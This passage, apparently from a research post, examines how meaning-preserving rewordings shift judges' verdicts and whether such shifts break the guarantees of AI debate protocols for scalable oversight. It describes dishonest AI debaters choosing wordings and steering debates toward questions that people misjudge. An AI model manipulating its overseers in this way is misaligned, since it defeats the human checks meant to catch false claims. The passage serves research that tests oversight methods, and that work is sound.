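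*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses a rougher correction. It subtracts the largest possible error from each difference in outcome, adds the largest possible error to each distance, and takes the largest resulting ratio, or zero if all are negative. Suppose 20,000 judges read each version in the example. If the experimenters allow two standard errors for each share and none for edit size, they subtract about 1.4 points from each shift. The ratios become zero for the smallest edit, 0.06 and 0.08 for the middle two, and 0.09 for the largest, which now has the highest ratio. Sampling error has no strict limit, so allowing two standard errors gives only an approximate bound.

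In *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) use least-squares regression and prove that their estimate approaches the true Lipschitz constant despite noise. Keslin and colleagues describe the method as dividing the input space into boxes, fitting a regression in each and taking the steepest slope. Applying it to arguments would require giving each text coordinates, such as its embedding, and finding enough versions to fit a regression in each box.

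#### Extreme-value methods

Other methods estimate the largest ratio outside a sample from the pattern of large ratios within it. *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (Wood and Zhang, 1996) presents one for functions that can be evaluated without noise. The method repeatedly takes a fixed number of slopes and records the steepest each time. These maxima approximately follow a known distribution, whose location parameter serves as the estimate of the constant (Zhang, 1997, *Topics in Lipschitz global optimisation*).

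Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their method, CLEVER, estimates how much someone must alter an image to change the classifier's answer. They sampled points near an image in batches of 1,024, calculated the gradient (the local rate of change) at each point and kept the steepest from each batch. They then used the 500 resulting maxima to estimate the upper end of the distribution.

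CLEVER did much better than Wood and Zhang's method on these networks. For one classifier of small photographs, an attack succeeded with an average alteration of 0.37. CLEVER estimated that alterations were safe below 0.15, which is consistent with that attack, but Wood and Zhang's method put the limit at about 2.5. Its slopes between random pairs of points probably missed the steep directions because an image has thousands of dimensions.

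On Inception-v3, a larger network, CLEVER's supposedly safe limit exceeded the size of a successful attack for 15–25% of images by one measure of distance. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He gave the example of a classifier that first rounds its input, so its output changes only where the input crosses from one rounded value to the next. Random samples nearly always land between these points, where the output is flat, so a very sensitive classifier would appear almost perfectly stable under CLEVER.

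*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that sampling many altered images would probably get past regions where the gradient is uninformative, but accepted that rounding needed separate treatment. The reply helps with ordinary networks, but the estimate is still not a guarantee.

These methods are poorly suited to human verdicts. People have no gradient to calculate, so only the slope method is available. That method assumes the slopes are measured without noise. If sampling error dominates the largest ratios, the fitted upper end will mostly reflect the number of judges.

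A guaranteed upper bound on verdict movement per edit requires access to the judge's internal workings, so it can't be calculated for human judges. Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtain one for convolutional text classifiers, a simple type of neural network, by multiplying the bounds for the individual layers. On a data set of news articles, they could guarantee that the classifier's answer would be correct after any single-character edit for 38.80% of articles, and after any two such edits for 13.93%.

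### When verdicts jump

Edit size cannot predict how far verdicts move when meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits are pooled. Replacing "excludes" with "includes" in the caffeine objection changes its meaning, but the edit has a size of only 0.053. If the share of judges who see a flaw then falls from 70% to 20%, as it should, the ratio of verdict movement to edit size is about 9.5.

The edits that Chen, Chen and colleagues gave their machine judges show the same problem. Strengthening a quantifier typically changed a sentence's length by 3.2% and removing a condition by 13.0%, yet the judges changed their verdicts more often after the quantifier edits. The experimenters couldn't have matched the two kinds of edit for size, because deleting a condition is never a small edit. The sensitivity constant makes sense only for edits that preserve meaning.

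A single constant, the largest ratio of verdict shift to edit size, may describe the judges badly. Such a maximum always exists. The smallest edit to a 19-word sentence has size 1/19, or about 0.053, and a verdict probability can move by at most 1, so the ratio can't exceed 19. But a ratio near 19 wouldn't help predict the effect of untested edits. The constant is informative only if small edits reliably cause small shifts. Instead, seven replacements might leave the verdicts unchanged while an eighth, such as "throws out" for "excludes", moves them a lot.

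A shift that does not shrink to zero as edits get smaller is one sign of a jump. Fitting a line with a free intercept to the example gives a shift of 0.7 points plus 0.11 per unit of edit size. If a large experiment found an intercept clearly above zero while unedited repeats showed no shift, that would mean even tiny edits move verdicts.

To find an individual jump, experimenters can break a large edit into steps. Suppose a paraphrase makes eight replacements and raises the share of "yes" from 50% to 58%:

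1. Write the seven versions in between, each with one more replacement than the last, and have people check that all nine mean the same.
2. Show the version with four replacements to a new group of judges. If the effects of the replacements add up evenly, about 54% will say "yes". If one replacement causes the whole shift, the share will be near 50% or 58%.
3. Repeat the test on the half that contains the shift, until the two remaining versions differ by one replacement.
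4. Show those two versions to new judges, because the search may have followed a chance fluctuation.
5. Make the same replacement first instead of in its original place. If the shift moves with it, the particular phrase is responsible rather than the total amount of editing.

With 2,000 judges per version, the midpoint in step 2 would differ from an even progression by four points, with a standard error of 1.4. Steps 2 to 4 would take 14,000 judges, including those who read the two ends. The search can miss two equal jumps on opposite sides of the midpoint, because the midpoint result then matches a steady rise. Testing all nine versions would avoid this but take 18,000 judges, not counting any confirmation. With a machine judge, testing every version is cheap enough to be the default.

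If a single replacement accounts for most of the shift, people who have not seen the verdicts should check again whether it means the same as the original wording. If they still think it does, the experimenters should report the phrase and how far it moved the verdicts separately, because an average slope would spread its effect over the other seven replacements, which did little or nothing.

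## Comparing measured shifts with debate tolerances

A rewording that moves verdicts by five points may be harmless under one debate protocol but invalidate the guarantee of another. To determine its effect on a given protocol, experimenters have to work out how far the rewording can move a single answer, and then how far such answers can move the protocol's output. The calculations below use invented measurements, so their results are only illustrations.

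### From an edit to the plan's conclusion

Suppose an edit changes a quarter of the words in a question, and the largest ratio of verdict shift to edit size is 0.20. Then

largest verdict shift = 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

The average slope would give too small a figure, because a debater would look for the edits that move verdicts most.

In doubly-efficient debate, the probability that the researcher's plan outputs "yes" then changes by less than *K* times this shift. The bound is the same whether debaters reword one question or all of them, because *K* accounts for how the plan combines its answers.

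The theory assumes that the plan reaches the right conclusion with probability above 2/3. The right conclusion keeps its majority if the probability falls by no more than 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6. For a shift of five points:

| *K* | The probability falls by less than | It stays above | Majority guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 61.7% | Yes |
| 2 | 10 points | 56.7% | Yes |
| 3 | 15 points | 51.7% | Yes |
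| 4 | 20 points | 46.7% | No |

At *K* = 4 the plan may still be right most of the time. The bound allows for the worst combination of changed answers, and many plans start out right well over 2/3 of the time. A plan that starts at 90% would stay above 70%.

At *K* = 3, the plan is still right more than half the time, but the margin may be very small. If each run were right with probability 2/3, a majority vote over about 20 runs of the whole plan would be right 95% of the time. If that probability were 51.7%, reaching 95% would take about 2,400 runs.

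The debate has less room than the plan, because its proof also has to allow for sampling error and for small errors in the debater's stated probabilities. If the shift is added to the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater with a true claim wins with probability at least

(49/50)² × (2/3 − 1/150 − *K* × verdict shift).

With no shift, this minimum is 63.4%. A five-point shift lowers it to 53.8% at *K* = 2 and 49.0% at *K* = 3. So at *K* = 3 the plan is sure to keep its majority, but the proof no longer guarantees that the honest debater wins more than half the time.

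Experimenters can also work backwards from the tolerance to a limit on edits. With *K* = 3 and a ratio of 0.20, the plan keeps its majority as long as no edit changes more than about 28% of the words. This limit is useful when a program edits the text before raters read it, because developers can cap how much the program changes. Debaters who write their own text have no such cap, so for them the relevant number is the largest verdict shift between any two equivalent wordings, however different.

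### When the margin of 1/600 applies

The published protocol's check is far stricter. At *K* = 1, it requires a debater's stated probability to be within 1/600 of the share that raters give. A five-point shift is 30 times this margin, yet the plan itself can tolerate a shift of 16.7 points at *K* = 1.

The plan's limit is how far rewording may move people's answers before the conclusion is in doubt, whereas the margin of 1/600 sets how accurately a debater must predict the answers to one exact wording.

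Rewording can put a debater's estimate outside the margin if the debater predicts the answers to one wording and raters see another. This could happen if a program shortens, translates or standardises questions before raters see them. Suppose 75% of raters would see a flaw in the debater's text but only 73% would see one in the standardised text. An honest debater who states 0.75 is then off by 12 times the margin and loses the challenge. The protocol also instructs an honest opponent to challenge when its estimate differs from the claim by 1/300 or more, so an opponent that knows the standardised text would challenge the honest debater.

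Developers can avoid this by fixing the exact text, including the instructions to raters, before the debater states a probability. Otherwise they would have to show that their program never shifts a verdict by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

1/600 is a constant from the proof, not a natural threshold for human stability. The Lean version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, uses different constants. It also defines the Lipschitz condition separately for each input, while the paper requires the same *K* for every input. Under the Lean definition, a plan that is fragile on another question can still have a small *K* on the question under debate.

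### Counting changed answers

The relevant measure for ρ-stability and ε-robustness is how often a yes-or-no answer changes. This is the share of questions on which the majority changes if a protocol records a panel's majority verdict, or the flip rate if it records one judge's answer to each question. Experimenters should not subtract the repeat baseline for this purpose, because the argument has to hold despite all the flips, whatever their cause.

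If ρ = 4 and each answer has a 5% chance of changing, the conclusion can be wrong up to 20% of the time, as in the example of the 90 drug studies.

This limit covers a single split of a claim into subclaims. In a recursive argument, each conclusion becomes an answer at the level above, so the limit is multiplied by ρ at each level. It reaches 80% after two levels and gives no protection after three. To keep the error at the top within 20% over three levels, each final answer could change at most 0.3% of the time.

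The 5% must also hold for each subclaim separately. An average flip rate of 5% could mean that the verdicts on 95 of 100 subclaims never change and the verdicts on the other five always do. The largest chance of a change is then 100%, so the limit is useless.

ε-robustness sets a limit on the number of changed answers. Take a computation with 100 answers whose output survives any ten changes. At a flip rate of 5%, five answers change on average, but the risk of exceeding ten depends on whether flips occur together:

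| Pattern of flips | Chance of more than ten flips |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.15% |
| Flip rate varies between debates, with an average of 5% | 13% |
| Either eleven flips or none | 45% |

The middle row assumes that the flip rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, so most debates have few flips and some have many. The last row is the worst case, because the average would exceed five if more than 5/11 of debates had eleven or more flips. A debate with more than ten flips would lose the guarantee, though its output might still be right.

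The limit of 1/ε on ρ that Li and colleagues derived gives almost the same worst case. The limit is 10 in this example, and 10 × 5% is 50%. The exact figure is 45% because it takes eleven changes, not ten, to break the limit.

Flips are likely to cluster when one debater writes all the questions, since a phrase that misleads people in one question can mislead them in the next. In a comment on Geoffrey Irving's post about systematic human error, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that some causes of error produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce directed and predictable ones. Experimenters should therefore reword every question in a debate, count the flips, and repeat this over many debates. The share of debates with more than ten flips is a better guide to the risk than the average flip rate.

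Asking more questions reduces the risk from independent flips but does little about correlated ones. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a single-prover protocol on images of handwritten digits, using majority votes over random partial views. The researchers selected 50 images for which changing up to 32 of the 256 answers (one eighth) does not change the output. At a flip rate of 5%, more than 32 answers would flip in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs if the flips were independent, but the share could be up to 39% of runs if they were correlated.

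The researchers acknowledge that these selected images do not show that other images or more complex computations are robust. They also note that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about robustness in the tasks for which people would need such a protocol.

### Why a non-significant difference is not a pass

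Suppose 200 judges read each version of an argument and half of each group answer "yes". The observed difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +10 points, so a true shift of nine points is compatible with this result. If experimenters counted every non-significant difference as a pass, recruiting fewer judges would make it easier to pass.

Drug companies face the same problem when they want to show that a new painkiller works about as well as an old one. The statistical software company SAS says in its documentation that an ordinary hypothesis test is inappropriate for showing similarity, and recommends a noninferiority or equivalence test instead.

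An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the shift is too large, and the data have to show otherwise. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* gives the two hypotheses, where δ is the margin:

- null hypothesis: |*p*₁ − *p*₂| ≥ δ
- alternative hypothesis: |*p*₁ − *p*₂| < δ

Experimenters run two one-sided tests, one against a rise of δ or more and one against a fall of δ or more. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. They need to choose δ from the protocol before they see the verdicts.

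NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, provides a formula that also works for verdicts. With equal groups and 80% power, the number of judges per version is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / (δ − |true shift|)².

If judges are evenly divided and the wording has no effect, a margin of five points requires

*n* = 8.564 × 0.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,700.

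The formula gives 219 people per group for a success rate of 85% and a margin of ten points, which matches UC Davis Health's answer for the same example.

The cost depends heavily on which limit the experimenters want to test:

| *K* | Largest shift at which the plan keeps its majority | Judges per version | Margin in the published check | Judges per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 points | 155 | 1/600 | 1.5 million |
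| 2 | 8.3 points | 620 | 1/1,200 | 6.2 million |
| 3 | 5.6 points | 1,390 | 1/1,800 | 13.9 million |
| 4 | 4.2 points | 2,470 | 1/2,400 | 24.7 million |

An experiment on people could test the plan's limits for a few questions. The published margins are out of reach.

These numbers assume a true shift of zero. If the wording moves verdicts by two points, the formula gives about 4,760 judges per version to show that the shift is below five points. If only a rise in "yes" answers would help a dishonest debater, a single one-sided test is enough, and it takes about 1,240 judges per version when the true shift is zero.

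Showing both versions to the same judges would reduce the required sample further. With a flip rate of 0.15, about 510 people could test a five-point margin. However, measured shifts shrink when the same people judge twice, which can produce a false pass. A true shift of six points that shrinks by a fifth would measure 4.8 points, inside the margin. A pass should therefore depend on judges' first answers, which requires the larger sample.

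### The largest shift over all questions

Passing on one question doesn't mean a judge will pass on the next. Suppose rewording has no effect on 99 questions out of 100 but moves the verdict by 50 points on the other. The average shift is half a point, but the Lipschitz bound depends on the 50-point shift, and a debater has a strong incentive to steer the argument towards that question.

Experimenters who test 20 questions therefore need each one to pass separately. If each test has 80% power, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time, even when wording has no effect. To have an 80% chance that all 20 pass with a five-point margin, experimenters need about 3,500 judges per version of each question, or 140,000 verdicts in total.

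No sample can rule out a large shift on a question outside it. If experimenters draw 59 questions at random and find no shift above the margin, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the questions in that pool have one, leaving aside errors in the individual tests. This result limits the share of questions with shifts above the margin, but not the size of those shifts. That could be enough for a protocol that tolerates a small share of wrong answers, provided the debaters' questions come from the same pool. It is not enough for the Lipschitz condition, because a single very sensitive question can make the bound useless.

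### Searching for the most damaging wording

Trained debaters will not pick wordings at random, so experimenters should also search for the meaning-preserving edit that moves verdicts most. For one question, they could proceed as follows:

1. A trained debater, or several language models, write many rewordings. People who have not seen any verdicts remove those that change the meaning, leaving 100.
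2. A separate group of 200 judges reads each rewording.
3. New checkers examine the wording with the largest shift and confirm that it means the same as the original.
4. Fresh judges, about 1,700 per version, read either that wording or the original.
5. The experimenters compare the new 90% confidence interval with the protocol's limit.

The second check of meaning is necessary because the search favours rewordings that the first checkers approved by mistake. If they missed an edit that weakens the objection, that edit will probably shift more verdicts than a faithful paraphrase and rank first.

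Fresh judges are necessary because the search also favours rewordings that scored high by chance. With 200 judges per wording, the share of "yes" verdicts has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even if none of the 100 rewordings had any effect, the highest share would be about nine points above the true share on average.

Now suppose the rewordings do have real effects, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of four points. The winner of the search would show a shift of about 13.4 points on average, but only about 7.5 when fresh judges read it. With 1,700 judges per version, the 90% interval around 7.5 runs from about 4.7 to 10.3 points. Comparing this with the plan's limits gives three different results:

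- At *K* = 1, the limit of 16.7 is above the whole interval, so this wording passes.
- At *K* = 2 or 3, the limit of 8.3 or 5.6 is inside the interval, so the experiment is inconclusive.
- At *K* = 4, the limit of 4.2 is below the whole interval, so the bound no longer guarantees a majority.

The search can still miss the most damaging wording. In this example, the strongest of the 100 rewordings would raise the share by about ten points on average, but a weaker one often scores higher by chance. The experimenters could make this less likely by testing the ten highest-scoring wordings on a second set of judges before choosing one. The search would still not cover wordings that nobody wrote, so it can't be used to certify that judges are steady enough for a protocol.

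### Natural and debate-induced questions

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of wordings. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the distribution induced by debate, which is the questions people receive once the debaters have learned to play well. He warns that the two could be very different, because debaters might concentrate on strange questions, mostly from the small share that people get wrong.

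Suppose rewording reverses the majority verdict on 2% of ordinary questions, and a protocol tolerates 5%. In an experiment with ordinary questions, judges would seem steady enough. But if trained debaters steer 40% of their debates to the questions where rewording reverses the verdict, the protocol will fail far more often than we would expect from the experiment.

Experimenters can sample the induced questions directly. Irving notes that developers can learn the distribution of these questions from the trained debaters' behaviour, but may not know the natural distribution. Experimenters could freeze the debaters, run several hundred debates, and collect the final questions exactly as the judges would see them. A neutral writer would then reword each question, and separate groups of judges would read the two versions. The difference between the groups' verdicts shows how much the debater's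 wording contributed.

The sample goes out of date as training continues, because debaters learn new ways to win. Developers would need to repeat the experiment on later versions of the debaters, especially after a sudden rise in one side's win rate. They can reasonably start with ordinary questions before any debaters exist, but good results on those questions don't establish that the protocol is safe.

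### Measuring error without an answer key

One objection to Irving's proposal was that nobody can measure how often people are wrong when the right answers are unknown. Rewording questions partly gets around this problem. Two wordings of a yes-or-no question that mean the same thing have the same correct answer. If the majority says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, at least one majority is wrong, and experimenters can tell this without knowing which.

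Suppose experimenters test 100 questions in two equivalent wordings each, and the majority verdict differs on eight. At least eight of the 200 majority verdicts are then wrong, so the error rate is at least 4%. In general,

error rate ≥ (share of questions on which the two majorities differ) / 2.

Testing more wordings can reveal more errors. If eleven of sixteen equivalent wordings produce a majority for "yes" and five produce a majority for "no", at least five of the sixteen verdicts are wrong.

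The method gives no upper bound on the error rate. The majorities agree on the other 92 questions, but people may be wrong about any number of them, for instance because every wording relies on the same false belief. The true error rate in this example could be anywhere from 4% to 96%.

When a vote is close, chance alone can produce different majorities for two wordings. If 51% of people would say "yes" to both wordings and 201 judges read each, the two majorities will differ almost half the time. Experimenters should count a question only when the share saying "yes" is clearly above 50% for one wording and clearly below 50% for the other. They should also have people recheck that the two wordings in each counted pair mean the same thing. If three of the eight pairs turn out not to be equivalent, the lower bound falls from 4% to 2.5%.

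The argument also assumes that a correct answer exists apart from what people say. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier formal analyses instead treat human judgements as defining what is correct. On that view, different answers to two equivalent wordings involve no error. The paper's own protocol allows for people being wrong, with separate limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Different answers to equivalent wordings are evidence of error only under an approach like this.

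A lower bound on people's error rate can show that they are wrong too often for a debate protocol, but it can't show that they are right often enough. If the protocol tolerates errors on 3% of questions and the lower bound is 4%, its guarantee doesn't hold on that set of questions. If the lower bound is 1%, the protocol might be safe, or people might be wrong on a third of the questions but give the same wrong verdicts when the arguments are reworded.
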